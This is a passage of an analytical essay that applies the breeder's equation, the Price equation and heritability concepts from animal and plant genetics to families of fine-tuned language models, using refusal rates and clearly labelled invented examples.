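The breeder's equation can give wrong predictions even when breeders choose which animals reproduce. In the 1950s, Falconer found that mice responded unequally to selection for high and low body weight. The realized heritability was about 0.18 in the heavy line and 0.52 in the light line. Estimating heritability from relatives gives one figure for the starting population, so it could have matched at most one of these.

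One possible cause is a change that pushes both lines in the same direction. Inbreeding in small selected lines, for example, tends to make mice lighter, which slows the heavy line and speeds up the light one. The five invented parents show how large the effect can be. If developers use only the two strictest parents, the mean refusal rate falls from 0.80 to 0.69, although S is +0.15. If they use only the two most lenient, it falls to 0.52, with S at −0.15. Dividing the change by S gives heritability estimates of −0.73 and 1.87, both impossible. If the change is instead measured from 0.61, the offspring mean without selection, the estimates are 0.53 and 0.60.

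A scale with an upper limit can also make the responses to upward and downward selection unequal. If a population refuses 95% of prompts, a rise of one standard deviation in liability adds less than 5 points to the refusal rate, while an equal fall removes 21. No one seems to have selected a lineage of models in both directions, so unequal responses in models are a conjecture. But either a recipe that lowers refusal or a refusal rate near 100% would be enough to produce them, and both exist.

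The response to selection also plateaus when a trait reaches a limit. Breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896. After about a hundred generations, the line selected for more oil had gone from under 5% to about 20%. The line selected for less approached zero, and the breeders stopped selecting it because there was hardly any oil left to measure. A group of base models that all refuse every prompt in a test has reached the same kind of limit, since its refusal rate on that test can't rise further.

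One striking failure occurred in hens. When breeders selected hens by their individual egg counts, some lines became more aggressive, and birds in shared cages pecked one another, sometimes to death.

### A common cause of the trait and the offspring

Kruuk and colleagues suggest that nutrition explains the deer. The argument goes like this:

1. A well-fed stag grows larger antlers. In feeding experiments that *Spatial variation in antler investment of Apennine red deer* describes, a rich diet took antlers from 6 kg to between 11 and 14 kg in three generations.
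2. Good food also makes him stronger, so he wins more fights and fathers more calves.
3. Antler size and number of calves therefore go together, which makes S positive even if the antlers themselves contribute nothing.
4. His calves inherit his genes but not his food, so their antlers are no larger than average.

Heritability is still above zero, because some of the variation in antlers is genetic. The breeder's equation fails because it assumes that the genetic part of the trait contributes to the reproductive advantage in proportion to its share of the variation.

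For example, suppose some base models come from companies that also supply a strict system prompt and good documentation. Testers score the parents with the prompt, and developers choose the base models with good documentation. The derivatives keep everything in the weights but run without the prompt.

| Base | Refusal due to weights | Added by system prompt | Measured refusal | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
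| A | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The chosen bases, A and C, average 85 and all four average 80, so S is 5 points. Half the variance in the measured scores comes from the weights, so the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 2.5 points. The true gain is zero, because the weights of A and C give an average of 75, the same as the weights of all four bases.

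The remedy is to measure the covariance between reproduction and the inherited part of the trait directly. Geneticists call this the *Robertson–Price identity*:

change in mean = cov_A(w, z)

Here w is an individual's number of offspring relative to the average, and cov_A is the part of the covariance between w and the trait z that comes from breeding values. In the example, the covariance of w with measured refusal is 5, but its covariance with refusal due to weights is 0. If the trait alone determined reproduction, an extra point of z would lead to the same number of extra offspring whether it came from genes or from the environment. The genetic share of the covariance would then be h², and the identity would reduce to the breeder's equation.

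Morrissey and colleagues applied both methods to the sheep. The total covariance between weight and relative number of lambs was 7.5 kg, but the genetic part was −0.01 kg, with a standard error of 0.41. Because that error is large, they also tested directly whether genetic and non-genetic differences in weight had the same effect on reproduction. The effects differed, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). The evidence for a difference was stronger for leg length (p = 0.0006). For horn length, the breeder's equation predicted a gain of 12.2 mm and the identity 12.6 mm, so the breeder's equation doesn't always fail in the wild.

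They also warn that an older method, which relates reproduction to predicted breeding values, is biased towards the environmental relationship. The deer study used this method among others, and the environmental relationship there was probably positive, so the bias should have created a false association between breeding values and reproductive success. Kruuk and colleagues found no association, which makes their conclusion more credible.

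The time of measurement can also be the common cause that makes a trait appear to improve survival. In a population of snow voles in the Swiss Alps, heavier animals survived better and mass was heritable, yet the genes for greater mass were in decline. *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size* (Kruuk, 2017) summarises why. Researchers had caught the juveniles at different ages, which made being heavy look like an advantage. The genes for greater mass were associated with slower development, and slow developers risked meeting the first winter snow before they had finished growing.

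A base model's age could mislead a tester in a similar way, since an older model has had longer to collect derivatives. If older models are also more lenient, developers will appear to prefer lenient parents. Counting only the derivatives that appear in, for example, the first six months after release would reduce this error. No study has shown a common cause of refusal and popularity in public models, so this counterpart is a conjecture, but the owl experiment did show that a system prompt can strongly affect a measured trait.

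Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson, in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, argue that the equation gives valid predictions only if the analysis includes every trait that affects reproduction and is correlated with the trait being studied. An analysis of a single trait is therefore valid only when no such other trait exists. They expect natural selection to violate this condition far more often than artificial selection does. A laboratory that ranks ten base models by refusal and builds on the best is acting like a breeder. The public market for base models is closer to natural selection, because nobody records why developers choose the models they do.

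### Selection on correlated traits

The breeder's equation can also give a wrong prediction when it omits a trait that shares genes with the selected one. Suppose large sheep do leave more lambs because they are large, but the genes that make them large also slow their development, and sheep that develop slowly leave fewer lambs. Selection for size and selection against slow development then act on the same genes in opposite directions, and size may not change.

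In the earlier example with Lande's equation, the genetic correlation between benchmark scores and refusal was negative, so developers had to favour strict bases just to keep the average refusal rate steady. Someone who knew only that developers favoured strict bases and that refusal was heritable would have expected the rate to rise.

Adding traits to the analysis doesn't guarantee a better forecast. When Morrissey and colleagues analysed four traits together, the predicted gain in weight was still 0.55 kg, so none of the other three was the missing cause. The predicted gain in horn length fell from 12.2 to 5.5 mm, further from the 12.6 mm given by the identity. The team suspects that an error about selection on leg length affected the prediction for horn length through the genetic correlation between the two.

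For models, nobody appears to have measured the genetic correlation between benchmark scores and refusal, so this mechanism is a conjecture.

### Variation that selection uses up

Choosing the best parents makes the next generation more alike. Suppose a trait in a clonal population has a genetic variance of 50 and an environmental variance of 50, so H² is 0.5, and a breeder keeps the top 20% in each generation. This table shows the trait over three generations with no new variation.

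| Generation | Genetic variance | H² | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.38 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.30 | 3.6 |

The total response is about 15, but someone who used the first generation's figures throughout would predict 21. These numbers are approximate because the calculation assumes that the distribution returns to a bell curve after each selection.

Selection can also hide variation. Courau, Lambert and Schertzer (2026), in *The gene's-eye view of quantitative genetics*, explain that when selection favours an intermediate value of a trait, individuals with a gene that raises the trait do best if they also have genes that lower it. The effects cancel, so the trait varies less than the genes do. Recombination breaks up these combinations and releases the hidden variation. Merging models might do the same, but copying weights does not.

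Developers can replace lost variation faster than sheep can, because every recipe adds some. The loss of variation is well established for genetic algorithms but is a conjecture for families of language models. The popularity of a few parents, such as the Qwen models in Qiu and colleagues' collection, suggests that developers start from a narrow range of models, but it doesn't show that any particular trait has lost variance.

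### When the environment changes

Lewontin's point that heritability may not carry over to a new environment applies to the breeder's equation too. After light fine-tuning, derivatives of the earlier bases M and N refuse 95% and 85% of prompts, so the equation predicts that choosing M raises refusal by 5 points over an even mix. But if developers use a heavy recipe, M's derivatives refuse 45% and N's refuse 75%, so choosing M lowers refusal by 15 points.

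Pemberton lists related problems in wild populations. In *counter-gradient variation*, genetic and environmental differences affect a trait in opposite directions, so the trait looks more uniform than the genes are. The invented bases showed the same pattern when the lenient ones were given the strictest data.

The equation can also underestimate the response when heritability and selection rise and fall together. *Speeding Up Microevolution* (Husby, Visser and Kruuk, 2011) reports that in a wild bird population, temperature affected both the strength of selection and the genetic variance, which tended to rise together. Suppose h² is 0.2 and S is 1 in cool years, h² is 0.4 and S is 3 in warm years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. The average response is (0.2 + 1.2)/2 = 0.7, but multiplying the average h² by the average S gives 0.6.

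One documented case for models comes close. The two copies in *Similar Models Learn Differently* refused about equally, so a prediction from their scores would have been the same for the offspring of both, but one kept more of its refusals. One pair can't show how common this is. For refusal, reversals of rank between recipes, as with M and N, are still a conjecture.

### Hens that do well at others' expense

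A caged hen's egg count depends on her own laying ability and on how her cage-mates treat her. An aggressive hen may get more feed and lay more eggs while the others lay fewer. Choosing the best layer in each cage can therefore mean choosing the hen who most reduces the others' laying.

In this invented example, egg counts have a variance of 100, and hens' inherited effects on their own counts have a variance of 30. The covariance between a hen's effect on her own count and her effect on each cage-mate's is −12. Each cage holds four unrelated hens, and the chosen hens and cocks have a selection differential of 10 eggs.

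- The direct effect raises the daughters' counts by 30/100 × 10 = 3 eggs.
- Each cage-mate's inherited behaviour lowers them by 12/100 × 10 = 1.2 eggs, or 3.6 for three cage-mates.

The net change is −0.6 eggs, although the breeder's equation predicts +3.

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, avoided the problem by housing families of hens together and keeping or rejecting whole groups. He reported in 1996 that annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the third. Selection between groups favours hens that don't harm their cagemates, because the victims' lost eggs count against the group.

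Most tests of refusal involve one model at a time, so a model has no equivalent of cage-mates to harm. Such harm is more likely among models that work in teams, if developers select each one for its own output, though this is a conjecture. The breeder's equation can also fail for a simpler reason, which is that the average rank in a group of a given size is fixed. Socially dominant hinds have more calves, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Evolution and Genetics*, but if researchers measure dominance as a rank, its average can't rise, however heritable it is. The same is true of models' average rank on a leaderboard.

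### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that accounts for any change between two generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Δz̄ is the change in the mean trait from parents to offspring. As before, z is a parent's trait value and w is its relative number of offspring. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance is the *selection* term and equals S. The remaining term is the *transmission* term.

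The derivation uses only definitions. The offspring mean is the average of w(z + Δz), since each parent counts in proportion to its number of offspring. That equals the average of wz plus the average of wΔz. Subtracting the parents' mean from the average of wz leaves the covariance of w and z, because w averages 1.

The five parents complete the example. Developers use only the two strictest, equally often.

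| Parent's refusal, z | Relative offspring, w | Offspring's refusal | Δz | wΔz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.72 | −0.28 | −0.70 |
| **Mean 0.80** | **1** | **0.61** | **−0.19** | **−0.26** |

Selection adds 0.15 and transmission takes away 0.26, so the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.69 even though developers chose the strictest parents available.

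Of the −0.26, −0.19 is the transmission bias, the average loss with no selection. The other −0.07 arises because the strict parents lose more than the lenient ones, as they must when the parent–offspring slope is below 1. The slope in the breeder's equation already accounts for this extra loss.

Heywood (2005), in *An exact form of the breeder's equation*, relates the breeder's equation to the Price equation by splitting the total change into five parts. One is the linear response, which is the parent–offspring slope multiplied by S. Another is the transmission bias that is present with or without selection, and two more are biases caused by selection. The last is a "spurious response", which arises when the parents with more offspring also have offspring that differ from what the parents' own scores predict. Lundberg (2013) gives a three-term version, and *A generalised approach to the study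 and understanding of adaptive evolution* splits the Price equation differently, with the offspring's trait in the covariance.

| Split | Terms for the five parents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | 0.15 selection − 0.26 transmission | −0.11 |
| *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* | 0.08 covariance − 0.19 average change | −0.11 |
| Lundberg | 0.084 linear response − 0.004 spurious response − 0.19 average change | −0.11 |

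So "the effect of selection" is 0.15, 0.08 or 0.084, depending on the split. A developer deciding whether choosing strict parents is worth the effort needs the 0.08, because it compares the derivatives with those that an even choice of parents would have produced.

The breeder's equation predicts the total change only if every term except the linear response is zero or known. Heywood therefore regards h² as an approximation to the parent–offspring slope, not the other way round. He also prefers to measure the slope among the parents that reproduce. It is 0.60 for the two strict parents and 0.56 for all five.

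The breeder's equation also assumes a straight-line relationship between parents' and offspring's traits. *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* notes that the equation relies heavily on parents' genotypes having a normal distribution, which nobody can observe directly. Models with their refusals removed form a separate cluster. If fine-tuning preserves the gap between that cluster and the other models better than it preserves smaller differences, a single slope fitted to the whole collection will overstate the gain from choosing the strictest ordinary model.

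Some critics consider the Price equation empty. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to be told this, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general terms. He agrees that it is an identity and cannot be used to forecast without further assumptions. The values 0.15 and −0.26 therefore describe one generation, and a developer who applies them to the next needs a reason to expect the same recipes and the same choice of parents.

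The equation doesn't depend on genes, so people have also used it for human-made things. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies it to artefacts that successive people modify, where bias can come from which versions people pick or from how they change them. Separating these two sources of bias would also suit a public lineage of models.

### Transmission bias in models

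Transmission bias is the best documented of these causes in models. The studies described earlier often found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, though not in every lineage, and the metadata of models on Hugging Face also change in consistent directions. Nobody appears to have measured all the terms of the Price equation for a behavioural trait, which requires counting each candidate parent's derivatives as well as scoring both generations.

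An observer who doesn't account for both terms can miss a real response. *The stagnation paradox* describes work by Merilä and colleagues on the condition of young birds about to leave the nest. They used the name "cryptic evolution" for cases where breeding values improve but the measured trait does not. Among the five parents, the 11-point fall in refusal hides the 8-point gain from choosing strict ones.

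New arrivals cause a different error, because this form of the Price equation assigns every offspring to a parent in the earlier generation. Evans and colleagues greatly improved their forecasts for great tits by accounting for birds that immigrated after selection. Newly pretrained base models are like immigrants in a population of models. Suppose a third of next year's derivatives come from a new base and refuse 84% of prompts, while the rest average the 69% in the example. The overall mean would be 74%, and a tester who compared only the two years' averages would attribute the extra 5 points to the choice of parents. New bases do arrive, but their effect on the average refusal rate of public models has not been measured.

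## Does heritability apply when developers design the variation?

No stag decides how large his calves' antlers should be. Developers do make decisions of that kind. They test a parent model, pick out what they dislike about it and write a recipe to change it. This casts doubt on every heritability estimate for a lineage of models, by the following argument:

1. A parent–offspring slope measures inheritance only if the part of the offspring's score that it did not inherit is unrelated to the parent's score. This is roughly true of cattle, because the weather in a daughter's first lactation doesn't depend on her mother's milk record.
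2. Developers choose a recipe after seeing what the parent does, so the recipe's effect depends on the parent's score.
3. The slope then combines what the weights pass on with what the developers wanted.
4. The scores of parents and offspring can't separate the two.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes the stronger claim that modern AI systems naturally have no heritable variation, because most models are single entities that can't generate variation. This is true of a single model, but public derivatives differ from one another, and copying their weights passes those differences on. The open question is what a heritability estimate means when people have chosen the differences.

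### The slope as one plus a covariance

Let z be a parent's score and Δz the change that its developer makes, so the offspring scores z + Δz. The covariance of z with z + Δz is var(z) + cov(z, Δz). Dividing by var(z) gives the slope:

b = 1 + cov(z, Δz) / var(z)

For any set of parents and offspring, whatever caused the changes in score between them, the slope of offspring scores on parent scores is 1 if the changes are unrelated to the parents' scores. It is below 1 if the offspring of higher-scoring parents tend to gain less or lose more, and above 1 if they tend to gain more or lose less.

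The next table applies three invented policies to the same five parents. In every case the developer starts from an exact copy of the parent's weights. The figures are refusal rates in per cent.

| Parent | Changes unrelated to the parent | Every derivative tuned to 95% | Strict made stricter, lenient more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 95 | 42 |
| 60 | 56 | 95 | 56 |
| 70 | 74 | 95 | 70 |
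| 80 | 76 | 95 | 84 |
| 90 | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| **cov(z, Δz)** | **0** | **−200** | **+80** |
| **Slope** | **1.0** | **0** | **1.4** |

The variance of the parents' scores is 200, so the slopes are 1 + 0/200 = 1, 1 − 200/200 = 0 and 1 + 80/200 = 1.4. The copying is the same in every column. The last slope can't be a heritability because it is greater than 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Feldman as saying that geneticists introduced heritability to measure how predictably a trait passes from parent to offspring. Heritability serves that purpose poorly under the second policy. The derivatives' refusal rate is perfectly predictable, but knowing the parent's score doesn't help predict it. The parents' differences may still affect how much training is needed. The parent that refuses 50% probably needs much more training to reach 95% than the one that refuses 90%, so a tester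 who recorded the amount of training would see the difference.

A slope below 1 doesn't prove that developers compensated for the parent models' faults, because noise in the parents' scores and the loss of inherited habits during fine-tuning also lower it. Suppose r is the reliability of the parents' scores, c is the share of real differences that survives fine-tuning, and developers remove k points for each point by which a parent's measured score exceeds the average. The slope is then cr − k. If r = 0.9, the slope is 0.42 with c = 0.8 and k = 0.3, and also with c = 0.47 and no compensation.

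### Directed change on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues conducted the largest study of how derivatives depart from their parents, collecting the metadata of 1.86 million models and the recorded links between them. They compared relatives using only fine-tuning links, which gave about 191,000 parent–child pairs and 120 million sibling pairs. To measure similarity, they compared how often terms appeared in each model's metadata, giving less weight to common terms. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs, and similarity fell with the number of generations between them. In groups of one parent and two offspring, however, the offspring resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

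That suggests directed change, but models with many offspring dominate the comparison. A parent with 500 offspring contributes 500 parent–child pairs but 124,750 sibling pairs, so the result reflects the families of a few popular models more than the typical family.

Laufer and colleagues then followed single traits, including the licence. It changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links where both models' licences were known. For each pair among the 20 most common licences, they recorded the more common direction of change. A single ordering of the licences, with changes running from earlier to later, matched 132 of these 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. Random changes would fit any ordering only about half the time. The licences of Google's Gemma and several of Meta's Llama licences come early in the ordering, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 come later.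 Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms, since the Gemma licence requires developers to pass the agreement on.

The stated task, such as translation or classification, changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering, roughly from feature extraction, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English. Derivatives' model cards, the documents that describe each model, were about half as long as their parents', and about 30% contained wording that marks them as automatically generated.

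These results show that change is directed, but that doesn't quite establish the objection. Suppose half of all parents have a restrictive licence, scored 0, and half a permissive one, scored 1. The slope is then the share of permissive parents' offspring that are permissive, minus the same share for restrictive parents' offspring. If 10% of each type change to the other, the slope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If 20% of restrictive licences become permissive and none change back, it is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The overall rate of change is 10% in both cases, but the permissive share stays at 50% in the first and rises to 60% in the second. The slope therefore can't distinguish a one-way trend from random error, which is one more reason to report the change in the mean beside it.

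A change in one direction doesn't prove that developers intended it either. Software that writes metadata automatically would make siblings alike even if no developer intended it, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the Hugging Face site affect what people report. They offer their explanations, such as a market preference for openness, as hypotheses.

The traits studied, such as licences, are also labels rather than behaviours. Refusal is encoded in the weights, so a derivative may keep behaviours that its developer neither wanted nor noticed. The evidence on licences therefore probably overstates how freely developers can redesign behaviour.

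Some changes to behaviour come close to the first policy in the table because the developer had another aim. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) examines language models that developers had fine-tuned to handle pictures as well as text. It scores each attention head, a component that relates parts of the input to one another, on its association with answers that are true to the context. The scores of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those of its picture-reading descendants, even though the tests used different kinds of data for parent and offspring. The correlation between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, was only 0.04 to 0.08. Developers who teach a model to read pictures are unlikely to adjust individual heads for truthfulness, so the resemblance probably owes little to design. However, this is a correlation across the heads of two models rather than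 a slope across many parents, so it doesn't estimate heritability.

### Lewontin's conditions

One reply to the objection is that evolutionary theory never required random variation. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin specified no mechanism for the correlation, and he wrote that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from Mendelian genes, other material in the cell, or culture.

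Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that natural selection does not require random variation, though some authors disagree. He allows even variation "directed" towards what is useful, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. He also prefers to define heritability as the parent–offspring slope, because that definition requires no assumptions about genes.

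This answers the objection that designed variation rules out evolution by selection. It doesn't show that the conditions predict change, because transmission bias can cancel selection. In an example Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, richer individuals have more offspring and the slope is 0.74, but average wealth stays the same because offspring tend to be poorer than their parents.

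In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three individuals have a height of 1 and three have a height of 2. Five of them have one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth, a tall one, has seven offspring with an average height of only 1.57. The slope across the six parents is 0.86 and tall parents have more offspring, but the mean height stays at 1.5. This could easily happen with models, because a popular base attracts developers with many different aims, who may change it more than the few users of an obscure base change theirs. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring solves the problem, but as Godfrey-Smith points out, heritability then depends on who reproduces.

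The biologist John Endler requires more than a correlation between parents and offspring. His 1986 definition, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires their resemblance to be at least partly independent of a common environment. Two generations of models that one company tuned to the same target would meet Lewontin's condition but might fail Endler's.

### Breeders also intervene

Heritability is still meaningful in dairy cattle, even though breeders deliberately choose which animals reproduce. But a breeder who chooses a bull doesn't choose which of its genes each calf inherits, whereas a developer can choose both which models have descendants and what those descendants inherit. In the Price equation, breeders mainly affect the selection term, while developers also affect the transmission term.

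*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. Harris contrasts this with DNA, whose mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a descendant that has little in common with it. If every program designs exactly one successor, people have nothing to choose between, and the programs can get steadily worse. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of copies of itself. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that designed variation can remove the faithful copying that lets the effects of selection accumulate.

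Developers still do some ordinary breeding. Gilestro merged the same parents in several ways and kept the merge that a marking program scored highest. On hard tasks, the chosen merge beat the default one with every training seed. This kind of selection need not change the slope. If derivatives of every base vary by 5 points and developers always publish the best of ten, each family's published score rises by about 8 points, so the slope stays the same. If developers instead keep trying until a derivative refuses 95% of prompts, which is the second policy in the table, the slope falls towards zero.

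The comparison with breeders holds when a developer applies the same rule to every parent, but not when the rule depends on the parent's score, because the recipe's effects then covary with that score. Farmers create a similar covariance when they give the best feed to their best cows, but the feed's effects end with those cows, while later generations of models inherit a recipe's effects.

### Guided variation

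Researchers who study culture have worked on designed variation for decades. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled cultural inheritance mathematically in the 1970s. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, gave the name *guided variation* to a process in which people learn a trait from others, adjust it towards what they judge best and pass on the adjusted version. A simple form of it is

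z′ = az + (1 − a)T

where z is the parent's value, z′ is the offspring's, T is the target and a is the share of the parent's distance from the target that remains. With a common target, the parent–offspring slope is a. The next table starts from the five parents above, with a target of 95% and a = 0.6.

| Generation | Mean refusal rate | Standard deviation between lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 70.0 | 14.1 |
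| 1 | 80.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 3.1 |

Every parent has the same number of derivatives, so the selection differential is zero and the breeder's equation predicts no response, but the mean still rises. It would rise just as fast if every parent had a refusal rate of exactly 70%, because guided variation, unlike selection, doesn't require differences between parents. Guided variation also reduces the differences between lineages, which leaves less for selection to act on later.

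Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach a matching conclusion about speed. They compare populations that adapt to a changed environment by selection alone, by learning that offspring inherit, and by inherited learning combined with a search among several variants. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the best behaviour are rare at the start, and inherited learning removes that delay. When learning is effective enough, searching among variants is faster still. But if the individuals evaluate themselves against the wrong target, more search brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Similarly, if developers tune refusal to one benchmark, their derivatives may converge on that benchmark's score while no one checks the safety of their answers to other prompts.

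Developers have different targets, though, and they probably choose parents to suit them. The slope is then a + (1 − a)β, where β is the slope of developers' targets on their parents' scores. If a is 0.6 and targets are unrelated to parents, the slope is 0.6. If developers who want a strict model start from a strict base, so that targets rise point for point with parents' scores, β and the slope are both 1. This would look like perfect inheritance to a tester, although each child model loses 40% of its parent's distance from the target.

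The theory of guided variation explicitly accounts for intention, unlike the breeder's equation. The theory doesn't help a tester who has only scores, because one slope isn't enough to calculate both a and β. The tester would also need to know the targets, and the model cards that might state them are getting shorter.

### Inclusive heritability

A more radical reply is to stop separating the channels of inheritance. In 2010, Étienne Danchin and Richard Wagner proposed *inclusive heritability* for animals that inherit behaviour through culture as well as genes. It is the share of a trait's variance that comes from everything passed between generations. For models, that would include weights, a teacher's outputs, and any datasets or training scripts that developers reuse.

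In the invented crossed experiment, error accounted for only 4% of the variance in refusal. If developers hand down the dataset along with the weights, inclusive heritability is the other 96%. That is the right figure for predicting the next version from the same developer, who will probably reuse both. For an outsider who downloads only the weights and uses another dataset, 96% is too high, and the base's own share, 56%, is a better estimate.

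Some systems pass on more than weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes models that reproduce by copying their own genome, which includes the network's program code. A larger language model wrote the genome. Settings in the code can mutate and pass to the copies, so the copies inherit part of what would be the recipe in other systems. The researchers had observed inheritance and variation but not yet selection, because the original copied itself too well for any improvement to show.

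Inclusive heritability is also undefined when developers tune every derivative to a score of 95%. The developers' target passes perfectly from one generation to the next, but every derivative has the same score, so there is no variance to divide.

### Randomizing the recipes

Like the Price equation, the slope formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the terms of the Price equation have a causal meaning only under substantive assumptions about the causes. Randomizing supplies one such assumption. If a tester lists recipes and assigns them to bases at random, nobody can match a recipe to a parent's score. Any remaining covariance between parents' scores and changes comes from noise, chance, or the same recipe acting differently on different parents.

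The tester can then measure the effect of developers' choices by comparing derivatives made with randomly assigned recipes to those developers made from the same bases. If the slope is 0.6 under random assignment and 1.0 for the developers' derivatives, the difference of 0.4 comes from how developers chose their recipes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a behavioural trait.

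Each recipe has to specify training steps rather than a target result. A tester can randomly assign a recipe such as "Train on these 5,000 examples for three passes." But "Train until the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts" gives a slope of zero even when assigned at random, because the amount of training depends on the parent. Abandoning runs whose results look bad causes the same problem, so the tester should count every run.

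With one recipe per base, better parents can still get better or worse recipes by chance. If the recipes' effects have a standard deviation of 6 points and the parents' scores one of 10, these accidental matches give the slope a standard error of about 0.30 with five bases, 0.20 with ten and 0.11 with thirty. A crossed design removes this error. Researchers already make controlled pedigrees for other purposes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* built 25 trees by assigning each model a fine-tuning task, with the same settings throughout and five seeds for each kind of tree. The recipes in such trees don't depend on a parent's score, but these trees descend from only three base models, which is too few to estimate a slope.

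### A few dozen engineered bases

Randomizing recipes makes the variation among derivatives random, but developers still determine the variation among the bases, and a tester may be able to use only a few dozen bases. Bases from the same developer are also not independent parents. If a tester uses five bases from each of six developers, and bases from the same developer correlate at 0.5, the thirty bases provide about as much information as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent ones.

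Makers also watch one another, which can lower heritability by making their base models more alike. Suppose the bases' refusal tendencies have a variance of 100, recipes keep 60% of the differences between bases, and everything else adds a variance of 36 to the derivatives. The bases then account for 0.36 × 100 = 36 of the derivatives' total variance of 72, or 50%. If the makers all start tuning to the same safety benchmark and the variance between bases falls to 25, the bases' share drops to 9 out of 45, or 20%, even though the slope is still 0.6. A developer who relied on the 50% would overestimate how much the choice of base matters in the next round of releases.

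Developers can also try to change the slope itself. A calf receives half of each parent's genes regardless of what the breeder does, but a developer can try to build a base model whose refusals survive fine-tuning better than those of its rivals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* suggests that pretraining can have this effect, since its two copies refused about equally before fine-tuning and then lost different amounts. A slope estimated from thirty existing bases may therefore not hold for the next one, because its developer may have used the results to design it.
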